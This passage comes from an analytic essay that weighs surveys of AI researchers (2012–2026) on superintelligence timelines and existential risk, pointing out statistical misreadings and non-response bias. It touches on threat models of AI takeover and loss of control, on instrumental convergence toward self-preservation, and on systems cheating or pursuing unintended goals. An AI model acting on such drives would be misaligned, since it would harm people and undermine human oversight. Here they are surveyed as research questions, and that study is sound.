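Another reader, Harald K, objected that AI optimists are more likely to go into AI, just as people who hope to find life on Mars may be more likely to study planets. Alexander replied that he could accept this, but not from people who also dismissed outsiders as ignorant, because together the two objections rule out "ever trusting anyone". A third reader, Steve Johnson, answered that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons. Johnson was right about the logic, but Harald K's objection applies better to some of the four claims than to others.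 Belief in powerful AI may well draw people to the field, which would inflate the number who accept that it is possible, but those who expect a catastrophe have a reason to stay away, which would reduce the number who accept that it is dangerous.

Naam's article also kept circulating. On May 28, six days after Alexander's reply, Brown University's computer science department announced that another website, The Libertarian Republic, had quoted its professor Michael Littman. In the announcement, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, Polhemus (2015) repeated Naam's question about what actual AI researchers think and described Naam as turning to Littman "and three of his peers", without mentioning anyone who disagreed.

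### Who was missing

Alexander asked readers to name anyone he had forgotten. He later added a note to look into two more people, Edward Fredkin and Marvin Minsky. Minsky had helped found AI as a field and was 87. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that people might never regain control once computers had it, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky would have added a lot of prestige to the list, but a magazine quotation from 45 years earlier has the same weakness as the passages from Moravec and Good.

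Hassabis had a better claim to a place on the list because he led one of the world's most successful AI laboratories. Alexander mentioned him only in Legg's entry, as a fellow signer of the 2015 open letter. Schmidhuber was the only person on the list who had pioneered the neural-network methods then transforming the field. Alexander left out Hinton, LeCun and Bengio. All three had signed the open letter, but LeCun and Bengio thought catastrophe was remote. The ten living researchers on the list were all men, and none worked in Asia.

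Both writers could easily have drawn opposite lists from the 2009 AAAI panel. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Ng among the panelists, along with well-known researchers such as Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Peter Stone. McAllester, from Alexander's list, was on the panel, and so were Ng and Etzioni, two of the four researchers on Naam's. The writers quoted none of the panel's 25 members except these three and Horvitz, whom Alexander discussed as a skeptic.

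## How representative they were: the surveys of 2012 to 2016

Naam and Alexander each showed that some AI researchers held a certain view, but not how many did. Between 2012 and 2016, three groups sent out questionnaires to find out. The groups asked different people different questions, and others often misreported the answers, so the exact wording matters.

Such polls dated back to at least the early 1970s, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Müller and Bostrom (2016) mentioned Michie's poll when they reported their own in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

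### Müller and Bostrom: 170 replies from four groups

Vincent Müller, a philosopher of AI, and Nick Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked when HLMI would exist and how soon superintelligence would follow. Their working definition of superintelligence was a machine that greatly surpassed every human in most professions.

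They also asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to assign probabilities totaling 100 percent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Existential catastrophe (mean probability) | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 88 | 43 | 18% | 60% |
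| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 111 | 72 | 24% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 26 | 6% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% | 50% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18% | 75% |

Müller had organized the first conference, and he and Bostrom had organized or hosted the others. These meetings supplied 115 of the 170 replies. The number of people was slightly smaller because anyone in two groups answered once but was counted in both. Weighted by group size, the mean probability of existential catastrophe was about 22 percent among the conference-goers and about 7 percent among the other 55 replies.

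The overall figure of 18 percent therefore mostly reflects who went to those conferences. People who attend a meeting on artificial general intelligence tend to take the subject seriously. Those at the philosophy conference were often skeptical of claims that AI would progress easily, but most did no technical work on AI. Of the four groups, the 29 highly cited authors are the best evidence in the dispute about people who build AI. On average they gave a 60 percent chance to a good or extremely good outcome, 19 percent to a neutral one, 13 percent to a bad one and 8 percent to catastrophe.

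These answers are hopeful, but an 8 percent chance of catastrophe is still high. They also come from only 29 people, and the invitation may have influenced who replied. Müller and Bostrom told the 100 authors that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Anyone who thought the subject was nonsense had a good reason not to reply.

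At least one person, Hubert Dreyfus, refused for that reason. Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most-cited list, and got three more answers. The two new answers from highly cited authors put HLMI earlier than that group's average. Two answers are only weak evidence that the missing replies had not skewed the survey's dates early, and the comparison did not cover danger.

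Muehlhauser's December 2014 article for the World Economic Forum rightly used the most-cited group. But he wrote that "AI scientists" expected superintelligence to follow HLMI within a few decades, without mentioning that the median answer gave it an even chance of doing so within 30 years.

### Mistaking a probability for a share of experts

In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Alexander cited the same survey and wrote, "On average, 75% believe" that superintelligence will follow within thirty years of human-level AI. But 75 percent was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who believed it. At least half of them put the chance at 75 percent or higher, so at least half thought superintelligence within thirty years was more likely than not, though the share could have been far higher.

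The same month, the Epoch Times made a similar mistake about danger. According to the passage that DaveS7, in *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*, posted to the technology site Slashdot, "a full 18 percent believe" that a superintelligence would unleash an existential catastrophe. The 18 percent is the mean of everyone's probabilities. Here are three ways that ten people could produce it:

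| Ten answers | Mean | People who think catastrophe more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| All ten say 18% | 18% | None |
| One says 90%, nine say 10% | 18% | One |
| Two say 90%, eight say 0% | 18% | Two |

In the first case, everybody is somewhat worried but nobody expects a disaster. In the third, two people expect a disaster and the other eight see no danger. The Epoch Times described something like the third case, but the mean is equally consistent with the first.

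The newspaper made two smaller errors in the same sentence. It called the 170 respondents "leading experts", though only 29 came from the most-cited list. It also said the question was about what would happen if a superintelligence emerged, when respondents only had to assume HLMI. The second error is easy to make from Müller and Bostrom's abstract, which mentions superintelligence and then gives a one in three chance that "this development" turns out bad or extremely bad. That figure adds 13 percent for "on balance bad" to the 18 percent for catastrophe. Among the most-cited authors, the sum was 21 percent.

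Specialists still make related mistakes. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts, reported a forecast about the panel's own opinions as a plain probability. The average expert had predicted that 23 percent of panelists would say, by 2030, that AI progress most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected in the comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

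### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni distrusted Bostrom's survey figures and collected his own. In March 2016 the AAAI emailed an anonymous one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honor for people who have made significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by the research group that Katja Grace leads, gives the 80 replies:

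| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The AAAI had chosen its Fellows for their work in AI, whether or not they were interested in superintelligence, and 41 percent of them replied to the poll, a higher rate than Müller and Bostrom got from the most-cited authors. The poll is therefore good evidence that senior researchers did not expect superintelligence soon, and that a sizeable minority did not expect it at all.

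But Etzioni published the results in September under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, though he had not asked them about any threat. He justified this conclusion by calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that by this logic we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the experts who were not worried.

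Dafoe and Russell also argued that the poll agreed with Bostrom's figures. The median author on the most-cited list had put the chance of HLMI, a lower bar than superintelligence, at 50% only by 2050. Someone with that view would naturally have picked "more than 25 years" for superintelligence, since 25 years from March 2016 ran to 2041. Dafoe and Russell were right about this, and the Future of Humanity Institute pointed readers to their longer analysis, which found the two sets of results similar.

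They also overstated their case a little. They wrote that more than half of the respondents from Bostrom's top 100 saw at least a 15 percent chance of an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", and presented this as evidence about a threat to humanity. But "on balance bad" could mean mass unemployment, and more than half of 29 people may be only 15. They also joked that Etzioni could have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", but expecting something in more than 25 years is a weaker belief than thinking it inevitable.

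Etzioni responded on November 2, 2016. He apologized for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted the apology. He said they agreed that everyone should avoid personal attacks, that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still described his poll as "unique data on this topic" and did not address the complaint that it contained no question about danger. He wrote that "time will tell" on the rest.

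### The 2016 survey of machine learning authors

The third survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), was the largest and most careful. Grace and four colleagues contacted all 1,634 researchers they could reach who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015. Of these, 352 (21 percent) replied between May 3 and June 28, 2016.

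"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than Müller and Bostrom, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Averaging everyone's forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years. Forecasts varied widely, with respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expecting HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents were asked instead when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their average forecast was 122 years. If a machine can do every task, it can presumably do every job, so the 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

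As in the earlier survey, respondents divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes of HLMI. The median answers were:

- 20 percent for extremely good
- 25 percent for on balance good
- 20 percent for neutral
- 10 percent for on balance bad
- 5 percent for extremely bad, with human extinction as the example

These add up to only 80, because medians need not add up to 100 even when each person's answers do. If three people each put 100 percent on a different outcome, the median for every outcome is zero. When Alexander wrote about the survey on Slate Star Codex in 2017, he gave the neutral figure as 40 percent, which is 100 minus the other four. He then compared the numbers with those for the most-cited authors in the earlier survey and found them "pretty much the same". They do look similar, but the earlier figures were means, and a few very worried people can raise a mean a lot without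 moving the median.

In *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, Grace (2017) plotted each person's answers as a separate column. The answers ranged from great optimism to great pessimism. She noted that people who expect an extremely bad outcome don't necessarily want more safety research, since they might think the situation is hopeless.

### Russell's argument, put to his colleagues

Grace and her colleagues also showed some respondents an excerpt from Russell's November 2014 comment on Edge, the one about misaligned objectives, and asked three questions about it. Nobody else had tested how machine learning researchers in general reacted to the argument itself. The full wording is on AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and the results were:

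| Importance of the problem Russell describes | Share |
|---|---|
| One of the field's most important | 5% |
| Very important | 34% |
| Moderately important | 31% |
| Unimportant | 19% |
| Not real | 11% |

| Value of work on it now, next to other AI problems | Share |
|---|---|
| Much higher | 1.4% |
| Higher | 7% |
| Equal | 28% |
| Lower | 41% |
| Much lower | 22% |

| Difficulty, next to other AI problems | Share |
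|---|---|
| Much harder | 10% |
| Harder | 23% |
| Equally hard | 42% |
| Easier | 19% |
| Much easier | 7% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought Russell had found a problem of at least moderate importance, yet 63 percent thought work on it was less valuable than other work in AI. These answers are consistent if the problem is real but distant, or if nobody can do much about it until researchers know what advanced AI will look like. Ng and Brooks had made similar arguments in public.

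The 70 percent in the first result did not necessarily fear for humanity, because the excerpt left out Russell's strongest language. Its harshest phrase is that an outcome may be "highly undesirable", and it ends with King Midas and the genie in the lamp. A researcher who worried only about a robot vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt so it can clean it up again could honestly have answered "very important".

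In answer to a separate question, 48 percent of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time, about 41 percent wanted the same amount, and 11 or 12 percent wanted less. The question defined safety research broadly. Its examples included work on long-term existential risks, making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification, and policies to maximize AI's public benefits, so respondents could want more safety research without having any interest in superintelligence.

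AI Impacts summed up the results as "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". Support for the premises was broad, but only about 8 percent supported the conclusion that AI safety work should come ahead of other work. Alexander gave a fairer summary on Slate Star Codex, writing that large minorities or small majorities agreed with the arguments and thought them worth investigating, but only a very small minority considered the matter an emergency.

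Alexander was less careful when he estimated how many experts thought AI might arrive soon, become superintelligent quickly and be hostile. He took the shares who accepted each idea to be 50, 40 and 70 percent, and multiplied them to get 14 percent. Multiplying works only if people's answers to the three questions are unrelated, as he partly acknowledged. With those shares, anywhere from none to 40 percent of the respondents could have accepted all three ideas.

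Grace's team also asked to what extent concern about AI risk came from misunderstandings of AI research. Grace (2017) reported that most of the 118 people who answered thought it largely did. Seventy-four explained what people got wrong. The most common complaints included that people underestimated how far away general AI was, overestimated what current systems could do, or expected AI to rule over or fight us. Grace pointed out that "people's concerns" covered both Russell's argument and reporters' fears of killer robots, so respondents may not have been criticizing Russell.

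### Matching the answers to the four claims

| Claim | Most-cited authors, 2013 | AAAI Fellows, 2016 | Machine learning authors, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Median 50% chance of HLMI by 2050, and 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | 75% expected superintelligence and 25% said never | Median 50% chance of machines vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI |
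| Danger | Mean 8% chance of existential catastrophe, given HLMI | No question | Median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, given HLMI |
| Research | No question | No question | 36% thought Russell's problem at least as valuable to work on as others |
| Priority | No question | No question | 48% wanted more safety research, broadly defined, and 8% thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on than others |

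Those who replied widely accepted that superintelligence was possible, which may have been a change from earlier opinion. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41 percent of 123 voters thought machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, according to Müller and Bostrom. Ten years later, a quarter of Etzioni's Fellows said "never", though he had asked a different question of a different group.

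The danger figures are conditional on HLMI being developed. If someone gives a 5 percent chance of disaster once HLMI exists, but only a 50 percent chance that it will ever exist, their overall estimate is 2.5 percent.

No question tested the research claim directly. Someone who considers Russell's problem less valuable than other problems may still want somebody to work on it, so the 36 percent probably underestimates support for doing some research.

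In January 2015, Popular Science had combined two claims: that AI researchers were "not worried" and that superintelligence was a low-priority research topic. The typical respondent in 2016 gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, which hardly counts as "not worried", but most respondents would probably have agreed with the second claim.

### People who did not answer

All these percentages describe people who replied. Non-response bias is the error that arises when they differ from those who did not. To see how large it could be, suppose first that everyone who stayed silent disagreed with a statement, and then that they all agreed with it:

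lowest possible share = response rate × share of respondents who agree

highest possible share = lowest possible share + share of people who did not reply

In the 2016 survey, 21 of every 100 authors replied, and 48 percent of those wanted more safety research, which makes about ten people. The other 79 are unknown. The true share among everyone invited could therefore be anything from 10 to 89 percent. The same calculation for other results gives:

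| Result | Response rate | Among respondents | Possible range among everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is at least moderately important (2016) | 21% | 70% | 15% to 94% |
| Society should prioritize safety research more (2016) | 21% | 48% | 10% to 89% |
| Superintelligence will come someday (AAAI Fellows) | 41% | 75% | 31% to 90% |

Of the most-cited authors, 29 percent replied, so the mean chance of catastrophe for the whole group could be anywhere from 2 to 73 percent, depending on how the rest would have answered. The 2016 survey's median of 5 percent has no useful limits, because more than half of the group did not reply and their answers could have put the median anywhere.

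These are worst cases, and the extremes are not believable. If the authors who didn't respond were half as likely as the others to want more safety research, the true share would be about 29 percent. Even in the worst case, a tenth of the authors invited in 2016 wanted more safety research and about 15 percent thought Russell's problem mattered, so these views were not limited to a handful of eccentrics. The surveys can't establish that a majority held either view.

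Two features of the 2016 survey make the extremes unlikely. Grace and colleagues did not mention the survey's content or aims in the invitation, so people could hardly refuse because they thought superintelligence was silly. They also paid respondents, which attracts people with no interest in the subject. But Grace reported that only three quarters of those who agreed to take part reached the question about good and bad outcomes, and some of the others may have left because they disliked what they saw.

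The researchers also looked up public information on 406 people who had responded and a random 399 who had not:

| | Responded | Did not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Women | 5% | 10% |
| Undergraduate degree in Asia | 31% | 34% |

The people who did not respond had about 65 percent more citations on average than those who did, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues called the differences between the two groups small, which is fair for the share who studied in Asia but not for citations. The gap matters to a dispute about what prominent researchers thought, because the more prominent ones were less likely to answer. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when someone expected HLMI, which suggests that the gap did little harm to the forecasts of dates. Grace and colleagues did not report whether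 citations or seniority predicted views on danger.

The 2016 survey's shortage of eminent respondents recurred in a similar survey in 2019, which was sent to 2,652 authors from the same two conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents had a lower h-index than people who did not respond. The h-index measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work.

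The software for Grace's surveys gave each person a random selection of questions to keep the survey short, so far fewer people answered some questions than took the survey. Critics have wrongly inferred that the rest skipped them. In 2016, 232 people answered a question about the intelligence explosion and 118 answered the one about misunderstandings. Random selection doesn't favor any opinion, but it makes the results less precise. With 118 answers, chance alone can shift a percentage by about nine points in either direction.

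### Surveys since 2016

These results describe what researchers thought before ChatGPT, when most of the people now working in machine learning had not yet published anything. Grace's group has repeated the survey with nearly the same questions, so readers can see what changed.

Grace's preliminary report on the next round, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave an even chance of HLMI within 37 years. The third round, in October 2023, was much bigger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to authors from six leading conferences and journals and offered each $50.

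| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) |
| Even chance of HLMI, same definition | 2061 | 2047 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | 39% | 54% |
| Russell's problem is harder or much harder than others | 33% | 57% |
| Society should prioritize safety research more | 48% | 70% |

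The median probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change, even though HLMI seemed closer and support for safety research had grown a lot. Respondents still generally did not think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. About 35 percent thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, and 38 percent preferred faster progress.

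The larger sample did not narrow the worst-case range, because the response rate was lower. Fifteen percent of those invited responded, and 70 percent of respondents supported more safety research, so support among everyone invited could have been anywhere from 11 to 95 percent.

In 2023 each respondent also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

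- Caused by future AI advances: median 5 percent, mean 16 percent (1,321 answers).
- Caused by human inability to control future advanced AI: median 10 percent, mean 19 percent (661 answers).
- Caused by future AI advances within the next 100 years: median 5 percent, mean 14 percent (655 answers).

The outcome in the second question is one way the outcome in the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet people gave it a higher probability. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a loss of control seems to have made disaster easier to imagine. The difference between 5 and 10 percent therefore means little. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the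 graduates first saw the odds of some other rare events.

Some researchers objected to the questions themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey emphasized "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. The questions were indeed vague about the mechanism, but a respondent who thought them baseless could enter zero, and the typical respondent entered a higher number.

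In October 2025 Grace answered several criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her best evidence that the sample wasn't skewed toward worried researchers came from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They were unlikely to have taken part to register their fears, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent. She added that about 95 percent of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit at the questions about extinction. This makes it hard to believe that enthusiasts produced the result, though the 85 percent who never replied may differ in some way that nobody has measured.

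Later surveys have not settled the question. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 50 percent more respondents than the 2023 survey, but a response rate of only 4 percent, according to AI Impacts. Grace ran a fourth round of her own survey in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025.

A small poll from March 2026 shows how much a survey's results can depend on who takes part. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for their probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median before the talk was around 50 percent, ten times the figure from AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares had added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which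 probably raised the answers, but they also pointed to self-selection, since people had chosen to attend a talk with that title. Most of the audience were not academics, let alone AI researchers.

In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the answers of 241 AI models with the 1,321 answers human researchers gave in 2023.

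## How much weight their testimony deserves

Even a survey that every AI researcher answered would show only what they believed, not whether they were right. Both sides of the press dispute skipped over that. Popular Science told its readers that "genuine" researchers knew better than Gates, and Alexander replied with a list of researchers who disagreed. Both were relying on an argument from expert opinion:

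1. AI researchers know more than other people about how AI works.
2. This knowledge carries over to judging AI's long-run effects.
3. The researchers who spoke had studied the arguments about superintelligence.
4. They reached their views independently.
5. They had no stake in the answer.
6. Therefore their statements are strong evidence about superintelligence.

The researchers' testimony can deserve some weight even if the reasons for trusting it don't hold perfectly. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company may still be right about the drug, so a sensible patient would give her advice less weight but wouldn't ignore it.

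### How good were the forecasts?

Nobody can check a prediction about superintelligence yet, but in 2016 Katja Grace's team also asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrower tasks. Two involved mathematics. One was to match the best contestants in the Putnam, a very hard contest for university students. The other was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". AI Impacts gives the median answers:

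| Task | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Years until a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 15 | 35 | 55 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 10 | 50 | 90 |

Other respondents gave each task a median 5 percent chance of success within ten years. Each person saw only four of the 32 tasks, so each figure probably comes from about 20 people.

The Putnam forecast was much too slow. The median respondent did not expect even odds of AI reaching the milestone until 2051. In December 2025, nine and a half years after the survey, a program called AxiomProver attempted that year's contest. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), a proctor supplied the problems as each part of the exam began. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* records that the program solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the exam and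 the other four over the following days. The best students sometimes solve more than eight in the time allowed, so AxiomProver may not have matched them that day. But Grace's team counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year of trying, and by that standard AI had reached the milestone or come very close.

The theorem forecast is harder to score. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372, about 234, as fully solved, and that at least three were of "Fields Medal level". OpenAI withdrew three proofs. Almost all the results came from one AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026),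 so the model worked autonomously. But people had chosen the problems, and the 2016 wording required the machine to come up with its own theorems.

The following month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof was therefore less autonomous than the 2016 milestone required, but far harder than an ordinary publishable theorem.

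Experts were still underestimating AI mathematics a year earlier. The median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. If the chance was the same every year, 60 percent over 15 years means about 6 percent in the first year, when it happened.

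However, judging the 2016 respondents only by their forecasts about mathematics makes them look less accurate than they were overall. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the forecasts for all 32 tasks after six and a half years. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. Progress had been faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in robotics and game playing.

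Levermore also gave the respondents a Brier score, which is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 10 percent scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, so lower scores are better. The respondents scored 0.19, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to everything. They would have done worse if all their dates had been 50 percent further away or a third closer. Levermore cautioned that people who are accurate about the near future may not be accurate about the distant future.

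Even with perfect forecasting, AI should have achieved about three of the 32 tasks by the dates to which the respondents gave a 10 percent chance. Two early successes in mathematics therefore don't prove that the respondents were bad at forecasting, but they are a good reason not to rely on any single date.

### Legg's record

Legg's dates have held up better than those of most of his colleagues, but it is too early to judge his main prediction. In 2011 he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, whereas the average forecast in 2016 was even odds by 2061 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers. He had also predicted a boom in AI around 2020, followed by a decade of rapid progress, which is roughly what happened.

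He was too optimistic about an intermediate step. At the end of 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind came close in 2022 with Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. Gato was about three years late and did not process sound.

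Legg's prediction for 2028 may be hard to score even in 2028. In an early interview quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he said that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". He also expected machines to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. That describes the AI of 2026 well, but it means he could say he was right while his critics said he was wrong.

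Luck could also explain an accurate forecast. If 350 people spread their guesses evenly over a century, three or four will name the right year whatever they know. Legg's case is stronger because he gave reasons, predicted the boom and kept the same date for over a decade. But readers remember his forecast partly because it now looks good.

### Why good forecasts do not settle the danger

Moravec and Russell both expected machines to surpass people, but only Russell was alarmed. Even if both are right about what AI will be able to do, that doesn't settle which of them is right about what happens next. The physicists who built the atomic bomb could calculate the size of the explosion better than anyone, but they couldn't use physics to predict whether governments would use the bomb again.

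Researchers have relevant expertise on part of the question. They have evidence about whether training gives a system the goals its designers intended, and about whether the system will cheat when it can. Whether companies will release a system they have doubts about, or governments will stop them, depends on economics and politics, where an AI researcher has no special authority. The likelihood of an intelligence explosion falls partly within their expertise, because it depends on both how hard AI research is and how much money and hardware people put into it.

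Forecasting errors do matter for the research claim. Ng and Brooks thought work on the danger could wait because advanced AI was far away, and many of the 2016 respondents may have agreed. That reason is weaker if researchers' forecasts can be wrong by decades. It was weak even by the respondents' own forecasts, because the median respondent who gave dates put a 10 percent chance on machines outperforming workers at every task within 15 years, by about 2031. Someone who thinks AI is probably 40 years away can still have good reason to prepare for the chance that it arrives in 15.

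### Had they studied the arguments?

Some critics had plainly considered the arguments for superintelligence risk. Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman gave a technical reason for doubting an intelligence explosion. Etzioni told The New Yorker for its 2015 profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (also published as *The Doomsday Invention*), that he had explored the philosophical questions decades earlier and found them too remote to think about productively. Other critics may not have done so. Alexander complained that an expert in Naam's article found superintelligence reassuring because "smart computers won't create their own goals", when Bostrom's worry was about the goals people give them.

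The best attempt to measure this came much later, in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS (the machine learning conference formerly called NIPS), and got 111 replies. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

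Field asked them how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk. Each person then read one of four short texts, one of them by Russell, and rated the statements again. The results include:

- 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well.
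- 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI.
- 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks.
- 41 percent of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, agreed that we can always just turn AI off. Among those who knew the idea well, 15 percent did.

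The people who knew least about safety ideas were the least concerned. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence that familiarity with the arguments makes people more concerned is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Concern may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the other way around.

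The safety researchers in the sample could produce such a correlation by themselves. Suppose 90 ordinary researchers include 30 who know the idea and 60 who don't, and half of each group think the risks are overstated, so knowing the idea makes no difference. Now add ten safety researchers who all know the idea and take the risks seriously. Of the 40 people who now know the idea, 15, or 38 percent, think the risks are overstated, compared with 50 percent of those who don't know it. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

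The reading test also counts against Field's explanation. If skeptics had never encountered the arguments, a good text should have changed their minds, but opinions barely changed, even though respondents found Russell's text the most convincing of the four. The test was weak because the texts took under five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, which leaves about 22 readers for each text.

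People can understand an idea without knowing the jargon for it. Most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but about half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives toward self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

The people who have studied a question most are a biased sample, because those who find a subject empty rarely spend their lives on it. Nearly all experts on theology believe in God, for example, but that won't much impress an atheist. Most people who studied superintelligence in 2014 had started out thinking it mattered. Russell's testimony is better evidence than most, since his reputation came from other work.

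### Did they judge independently?

Suppose a reader initially puts the odds of danger at 1 to 100, and each expert's warning doubles them. Ten experts who reached their conclusions separately would raise the odds to 1,024 to 100, or about a 91 percent chance. If all ten were repeating the same book, the odds would rise only to 2 to 100.

The worried researchers formed their views partly independently of one another. Russell credited Omohundro and Bostrom with parts of his argument, and Legg, Hutter and Schmidhuber had worked at the same institute. But Good had described the idea of an intelligence explosion before most of them started work, and Russell had been asking since 1994 what would happen if AI succeeded.

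The skeptics also relied on one another. When LeCun called for precautions in 2015, he added that "as Yoshua wrote, we have quite a bit of time", citing Bengio, who later changed his mind. Readers who treated the two men's reassurances about timing as independent were counting at least part of one opinion twice.

### Who had something to gain?

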